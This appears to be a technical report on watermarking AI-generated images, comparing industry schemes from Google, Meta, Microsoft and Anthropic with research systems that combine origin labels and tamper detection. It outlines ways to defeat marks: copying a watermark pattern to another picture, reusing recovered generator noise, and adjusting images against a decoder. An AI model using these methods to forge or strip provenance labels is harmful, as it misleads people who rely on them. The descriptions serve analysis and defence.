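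A positive result means that an AI system made or edited the file, but it doesn't show which. Someone could have Gemini make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, then present the mark as evidence that the whole picture is fake.

Google's detector has daily limits, and its terms ban automated bulk checks. Users must also sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, which Simons (2026) criticises in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. The ban on bulk checks is a bigger obstacle to independent testing. To confirm with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need to check about 3,000 unmarked images without a false alarm. Google acknowledges that heavy compression lowers accuracy and that false positives occur in very rare cases, but Rijo found no error rates in the detector's documentation.

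OpenAI offers developers an interface for building checks into their software, but it covers only OpenAI's marks. General-purpose AI models cannot replace the decoder. In Salamon and colleagues' tests on synthetic faces, Gemini's accuracy was 10% lower for images with SynthID than for a comparison group without it.

Google restricts access to the decoder because an attacker with a copy could adjust a synthetic image until the mark disappears, or a genuine photograph until the decoder detects a mark. Each answer from an online detector also gives attackers some information, so limiting queries makes attacks harder. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. They eventually want the public to be able to verify marks through cryptographic signatures, which would probably require larger payloads.

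### Meta's mark after cropping

Meta's watermark, Content Seal, shows why independent tests are useful. Meta introduced it in July 2026 with its Muse Image generator and said the mark would survive cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots. Reuters tested this claim, and Vyas and Davis (2026) reported in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after cropping.

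The detector recognised all 40 images before Reuters cropped them. It missed more than half after cropping to half or a third of the original size, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*. Clubic's *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA* (2026) gives the share recognised as 45%. (Yildirim gives it as 55%, but that would contradict the statement that the detector missed more than half.)

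The sample is small, and the result doesn't show whether cropping destroyed the mark or the detector's threshold was too strict. Either way, users couldn't rely on the detector after an ordinary crop.

### An identifier for each image in Microsoft Paint and Photos

Microsoft's Paint and Photos apps hide a different number in each image. The software developer Xusheng Li discovered this in August 2026 by analysing the apps' program files. Li (2026) explains in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* that the app sends the user's prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation, even when the user's computer generates the image. The server returns the moderated prompt with a 16-byte number called a GUID (globally unique identifier), which the app hides in the image's pixels after generation.

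If Paint fails to hide the number in an image, the user gets an error message instead of the image. Paint can also add a visible Copilot logo, but turning the logo off doesn't affect the hidden number. Microsoft says Paint also adds C2PA metadata, and users can save AI-generated images only in formats that preserve it.

The 144-bit hidden message consists of a fixed byte, the 16 bytes of the GUID and a check byte, which is the sum of the GUID's bytes modulo 256. If the bits read from unmarked images were random, about one image in 65,536 would pass both checks.

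The encoder rounds the usable width and height down to multiples of eight, which suggests that it works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as JPEG and SARI do. It also places each bit at least three times, which suggests that Microsoft wants the mark to survive some damage.

Using a new GUID for each request raises a privacy concern because it could identify the user, while a label only needs to identify the generator. If the server stores the GUID with the prompt or the user's account, Microsoft could trace a published image to the person who requested it. Analysing the apps can't show what the server stores.

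Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* describes the mark as merely a way to identify images made at least partly with AI. The article distinguishes it from GDID, a device identifier in Microsoft's telemetry that had recently caused controversy. The objection concerns what Microsoft could do with its records, so this distinction doesn't settle it. A search of the coverage found no reply from the company.

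The same concern could apply to other watermarks. SynthID-O's payload is large enough to hold a 128-bit GUID, and Gowal and colleagues list users among the things a payload can help distinguish.

### Signed metadata for Claude's files

Anthropic plans to embed a watermark in text generated by its AI model, Claude, and to add digitally signed metadata to generated files "where supported", according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The plan covers all models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026, and Anthropic is working on support for older ones.

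An image file would therefore get metadata rather than a watermark in the pixels. If it carried no other mark, it would lose its label on any platform that strips metadata. Anthropic has promised to help outsiders detect its marks and to publish the details later.

### The search for a block-wise Fourier label

A search of published documentation and recent news coverage found no major provider that describes using a fragile, block-wise Fourier watermark to label AI images. The nearest examples are the cosine and wavelet marks that Stability AI has used. Gowal and colleagues say that these made such methods popular again, despite their flaws compared with neural watermarks. Microsoft's hidden number probably uses blocks, but the available evidence doesn't show that it uses a Fourier transform. Companies publish little about how they embed their marks, so one could be using this kind of label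 without having documented it publicly.

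## Using one mark for origin and another for tampering

A robust label stays readable after someone edits the picture. Suppose a generator produces an image of a politician at a desk, and someone then adds a forged letter to the desk. The label correctly identifies the generator, but the generator did not produce the letter. A second mark that breaks wherever the picture changes could reveal the edit.

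### Labels on the wrong picture

A label can also end up on a picture it doesn't belong to. Many robust marks are faint patterns added to the pixels. *Secure hybrid robust watermarking resistant against tampering and copy attack* (Deguillaume, Voloshynovskiy and Pun, 2003) explains that an attacker can estimate such a pattern with noise-removal software and add it to another image. The attacker doesn't need to understand the message, and a detector then reads the copied label as valid.

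Marks in a generator's starting noise have a similar weakness. An attacker can run the generator backwards to recover the marked noise, then use it with a different prompt. The new picture carries the old mark, so the mark's owner may be blamed for it. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Guard*, made 2,400 pictures this way, and the origin mark passed its check in every one.

### Reading a robust and a fragile mark together

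Deguillaume and colleagues combine a robust mark, which carries a 64-bit message, with a fragile mark that protects each block of the image. For the fragile mark, the embedder computes a digest of each block and its neighbours and hides the digest in the least significant bits of selected pixels. Together, the two marks allow a more specific diagnosis than either alone.

| Robust message | Blocks that pass the check | Likely explanation |
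|---|---|---|
| Readable | All | Nobody has changed the image |
| Readable | Some | Someone has edited part of it |
| Readable | None | Someone may have copied the label from another image |
| Unreadable, or several different messages | Some or all | Someone may have assembled the image from pieces of marked images |
| Unreadable | None | Nothing links the image to its supposed source |

The third row is unreliable on social media, where JPEG compression leaves the robust message readable but breaks the digest in practically every block. An honest upload then looks as if it carries a stolen label. Deguillaume and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the strictly fragile version suitable only for files that nobody will modify.

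### How Dual-Guard locates an edit

Dual-Guard puts both of its marks in the latent of Stable Diffusion 2.1, one at the start of generation and the other at the end.

The origin mark uses Gaussian Shading. The starting noise consists of 16,384 random numbers, and the sign of each one carries a bit, so a 64-bit fingerprint fits 256 times. A secret key scrambles the signs so that each number still follows the normal distribution that the generator takes as input. The detector recovers the noise, as Tree-Ring's does, and takes a majority vote among the copies. It requires 99.5% of the 64 bits to match, which in practice means all of them.

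To embed the tamper mark, a neural network computes a small adjustment from the finished latent and the fingerprint, and the program adds it to the latent before decoding the latent into pixels. The company then encodes the finished image and stores the result, about 64 kilobytes, as a reference.

To check a suspicious image, the company's software:

1. looks up the record of the image that it is supposed to be;
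2. recovers the starting noise and checks the origin mark;
3. encodes the image and reads the fingerprint from the whole latent, which exposes a new picture made from copied noise;
4. compares the latent with the stored reference in 256 blocks, each covering 32 × 32 pixels.

Each block gets a score

Q = 0.5C + 0.3D + 0.2B,

where C measures whether the block's numbers follow the same pattern as the reference, D measures how close they are in size, and B is the share of fingerprint bits that a second network reads correctly from the block. All three run from 0 to 1. An untouched block might have values of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, which give a score of 0.96. An edited one might have 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55, which give 0.72. Blocks below about 0.89 become candidates, and the software discards groups of fewer than six because they are probably noise.

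### What the two marks catch

Xie and colleagues tested 2,400 images in each of four conditions. The local edits covered 13.3% of the image on average and included black patches, blur, copied objects and added text. DiffEdit uses a diffusion model to change part of an image according to a prompt.

| Condition | Passed the origin check | Passed both the origin and whole-latent checks | Raised a tamper alarm |
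|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| New picture from copied noise | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Local edit | 99.5% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| DiffEdit | 63.3% | 60.1% | 100% |

The complete system wrongly rejected 0.3% of the unaltered images. The third row is strong evidence for using a change-sensitive mark, because without the block comparison, 97.5% of the locally edited images would have passed as genuine.

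Dual-Guard is much better at detecting an edit than at locating it. In a separate test on 1,000 edited images, it flagged 93% of the edited area, but only 27% of the area it flagged had been edited. On average, it flagged 53.5% of the image. Xie and colleagues chose this balance because they consider missing an edit worse than flagging too large an area.

The tamper mark also lowers image quality a lot. The PSNR is 26.8 decibels, which means a pixel typically changes by about 12 grey levels, compared with 3.4 grey levels for the 2 × 2 Fourier scheme.

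The stored references are a smaller obstacle. For 100 billion images they would take up about 6.6 petabytes, which a large company could store. But the tests assume that the company already knows which record to compare the image with, and Xie and colleagues leave the search for an unknown image's record to future work. A newspaper couldn't run the full check itself without access to those records.

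### Dual-Guard after compression and resizing

The low error rates apply to unaltered images. Xie and colleagues report no test in which they compressed or resized a whole marked image. They used JPEG compression only as a local edit that the system was supposed to detect, and the system raised an alarm for all 300 images with a compressed patch. It also raised an alarm for every image with a blurred patch.

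Compressing the whole picture would therefore probably raise an alarm too, and so might shrinking and then enlarging it, which blurs fine detail. Xie and colleagues don't state how strongly they compressed the patches, so mild compression might still pass. The thresholds seem to leave little room for error, because every unaltered image raised an alarm when Xie and colleagues replaced the re-encoded references with generated ones but kept the same thresholds.

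The origin mark should withstand compression better than the tampering mark. An error as large as the one Gesny and Giboulot measured for Z-Image Turbo after JPEG compression at quality 50 would flip about 35% of the signs, but a majority vote over 256 copies would still almost always be right. If an image is compressed during upload, Dual-Guard might therefore identify the generator correctly but wrongly report tampering.

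### GenPTW: one system trained for both jobs

*GenPTW* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single system to carry a 64-bit message and reveal edits. Stable Diffusion's decoder enlarges the latent into a picture in three steps. GenPTW adds the message before the first step and adapts it to the picture's features along the way. At full resolution, it adds the message again at every position, so a local edit disturbs the pattern at the edited spot.

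GenPTW checks an image with three networks. The first extracts features, the second uses them to read the message, and the third uses them to map the edited areas. The third network also receives the image's fine detail, which a cosine transform separates from the rest. GenPTW needs no stored reference. Its PSNR is 39.6 decibels for images marked during generation and 35.6 for existing images.

Gan and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well the map matched the real edits. The score combines the share of the edited area that the system finds with the share of its flagged area that is correct, and a perfect map scores 1. For images marked during generation, GenPTW scored between 0.965 and 0.976, depending on the type of edit. Dual-Guard's 0.39 comes from a different set of edits and much coarser blocks, so the gap only roughly indicates the difference in precision.

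The message survived JPEG compression with 100% of its bits correct in images marked during generation and 99.6% in existing ones, though the results don't state the JPEG quality or include resizing. The scores for locating edits come from clean conditions, with no compression afterwards, so they don't show whether the map of edits stays accurate under severe degradation, as Gan and colleagues say their system does. A map that flags compressed areas as edited would be useless on social media, even if the message survived.

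Locating edits depends on parts of the system that reading the message barely needs. Removing the full-resolution step lowered the F1 score for locating edits from 0.973 to 0.901, but lowered the share of correct message bits only from 99.0% to 98.7%. Removing one of the adaptation steps as well lowered the F1 score to 0.721, while 98.6% of the bits were still correct. Gan and colleagues also note that doing both jobs inevitably changes the picture more than doing one.

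### RDIAS: a robust mark that describes the picture

RDIAS, a system from Ghorbanpour and colleagues, instead hides a short description of the picture in a robust mark. If the picture no longer matches the description, someone has probably edited it.

The description is a perceptual hash, a number that stays almost the same when an image changes slightly, unlike the hash in C2PA metadata. RDIAS uses pHash, which applies a cosine transform to the image and keeps the low-frequency coefficients. A common version records a 1 for each coefficient above the median and a 0 for each one below it. For example, the coefficients 61, −10, −36 and 24 have a median of 7 and give the bits 1001. If compression changes them to 58, −12, −35 and 26, the bits stay the same. If a new object changes them to 20, 45, −30 and 5, the bits become 1100.

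RDIAS computes 256 such bits and encrypts them with the publisher's private key. Anyone can decrypt them with the public key, but an attacker can't create a valid description of an edited picture. Copying the mark to an unrelated picture doesn't work either, because the description won't match that picture.

Because the hidden data is encrypted, one wrong bit can scramble the whole decrypted description. RDIAS hides the data with TrustMark, a neural watermark that kept 99.14% of its bits correct after JPEG compression at quality 70. If errors are independent, all 256 bits would be correct in only about 11% of images.

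The embedder therefore adds an error-correcting code, extra bits that let the reader find and repair a limited number of errors. The simplest code repeats every bit, and Dual-Guard uses it for its tamper mark. RDIAS uses a BCH code, which needs fewer extra bits for the same protection. Ghorbanpour and colleagues chose BCH after finding that TrustMark's errors were mostly isolated and spread evenly over the message.

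The encrypted data could still be too large. Ghorbanpour and colleagues give RSA, a common encryption method, as an option. Deguillaume and colleagues put a secure signature at 1,024 bits with RSA and 320 bits with an alternative called DSA. The comparison that led to the choice of TrustMark used only 256 bits.

### RDIAS on real platforms

Ghorbanpour and colleagues protected 2,600 images and asked ten volunteers to edit 1,300 of them deceptively, 130 each, using AI tools to add, remove and change objects. The researchers then passed edited and unedited images through Facebook, WhatsApp or Telegram. In a harder test, they sent 400 images through all three in turn. For faces, they swapped or altered the expressions of 100 people and simulated Facebook's processing.

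The results below apply when RDIAS allows up to seven of the 256 bits to differ. The false alarm rates follow from the published accuracy figures.

| Test | Edited images detected | Unedited images wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 99.0% | 2.8% | 98.11% |
| Three platforms in turn | 99.0% | 12.5% | 93.25% |
| Faces, simulated processing | 100% | About 2% | 99.0% |

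RDIAS tolerates ordinary processing far better than a fragile mark, but its errors add up as images pass through more platforms, and they matter more when edits are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images that have passed through one platform contain edits. RDIAS would detect 99 of them and wrongly flag about 275 unedited images. After three platforms, it would wrongly flag more than 1,200.

In separate tests, RDIAS wrongly flagged 3.75% of images after JPEG compression at qualities from 70 to 90, but only 1% after they were shrunk to between 50% and 90% of their original size.

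A perceptual hash covers the whole picture, so RDIAS can detect an edit but not locate it. Small changes, such as a different digit on a sign, may also leave the low frequencies almost untouched. Two unrelated pictures will practically never have matching hashes, but an attacker might adjust an edited picture until its hash matches, which the volunteers weren't trying to do.

RDIAS would also need changes before it could serve as a label. It treats cropping as manipulation and flagged every cropped image in its tests, but the EU's Code of Practice requires a label to survive cropping. A generator could report separately that the signature is readable, so the image came from this company, and that the picture no longer matches its description.

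### How two marks disturb each other

Every mark changes the image, so a second mark acts like noise on the first and can flip its bits. The first mark doesn't interfere with the second in this way, because the second mark's embedder works on an image that already contains the first.

Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse (2026), in *Signpost Watermarking*, tested pairs of robust neural marks by adding one on top of another. Most pairs coexisted well. PixelSeal kept at least 99.8% of its bits correct whichever mark they added. But TrustMark-P's bit accuracy fell from 99.6% to 72.3% under ZOETROPE, and to 68.7% on average when they also processed the images. An error-correcting code would struggle to repair that many errors. RDIAS also uses a version of TrustMark, so its designers would need to test any mark that a platform might add later.

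Adding two marks also alters the image more than adding one. Images marked with TrustMark-P alone had a PSNR of 47.4 decibels and those marked with ZOETROPE alone had 45.8, but images with both marks had 43.0. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the interference between marks by training a new mark to remain readable under several others. TrustMark-P kept 98.8% of its bits when they added this new mark on top.

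Two other tests found little interference. *Made to Measure* (2026) reports that three robust marks, embedded in every possible order, all stayed readable in 100 images. That test involved no compression or other processing. In *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), 98.1% to 99.7% of the bits were correct when HiDDeN and StegaStamp were embedded in the same image, and the results were slightly better when HiDDeN was added last.

 

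*Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) tested HiDDeN and StegaStamp watermarks in the same image and recovered 98.1% to 99.7% of their bits correctly. Results were slightly better when HiDDeN was added last. The test involved no compression or other processing.

Dual-Guard's marks hardly affect each other. The network read 94.0% of the tamper mark's bits correctly without the origin mark and 93.9% with it. The origin mark stayed at 100% with or without the tamper mark. Dual-Guard adds the marks at different stages of generation, which probably helps.

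A strictly fragile mark has to go in last, because any later mark would break it. Deguillaume and colleagues also keep the fragile mark out of the pixels that carry the robust message, and it changes the pixels it uses by at most one grey level.

### A block-wise Fourier mark as the second mark

A block-wise Fourier mark could replace the fragile mark in Deguillaume and colleagues' design. A 32 × 32 pixel area contains 256 2 × 2 blocks, with 768 usable coefficients. A 128-bit digest would need the lowest digit of only one coefficient in six, so it would be far less visible than the nine bits per block that Ghoshal and Mandal hide. The digest would have to cover the picture itself, which theirs doesn't.

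This could work in an archive that stores its images without loss, but not on social media, where compression destroys the lowest digits. The robust mark can't prevent this. It could help the detector undo rotation or resizing, but resampling the pixels would already have destroyed the digits.

Deguillaume and colleagues outline a semi-fragile version that makes more promising use of the Fourier transform. It uses the transform to describe each block in a way that tolerates mild compression, then hides the description with a more robust method. RDIAS uses the cosine transform in a similar way to describe the whole picture. In both designs, the frequencies describe the content and don't have to hold the hidden bits.

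### Fragile marks and digital signatures

A digital signature, such as the one in C2PA metadata, detects any change to a file and doesn't alter the image's pixels. But a single signature can't show where the change is, because its hash covers the whole file.

A publisher can get round this by signing a list of hashes, one per block. An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels divided into blocks of 32 × 32 would need 1,024 hashes, which would take up 16 kilobytes at 128 bits each. The list would locate edits as precisely as a fragile mark with the same blocks.

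| Method | Changes the pixels | Locates edits | Survives removal of metadata | Tolerates JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature of the whole file | No | No | No | No |
| Signed list of block hashes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fragile mark with a digest in each block | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RDIAS | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |

The fragile mark's remaining advantage is that it is stored in the pixels, so it survives when software discards the metadata but preserves every pixel value, for example when a newsroom converts files from one lossless format to another. In the platform test, all three sites changed the pixels too, so a fragile mark would have failed along with the signature.
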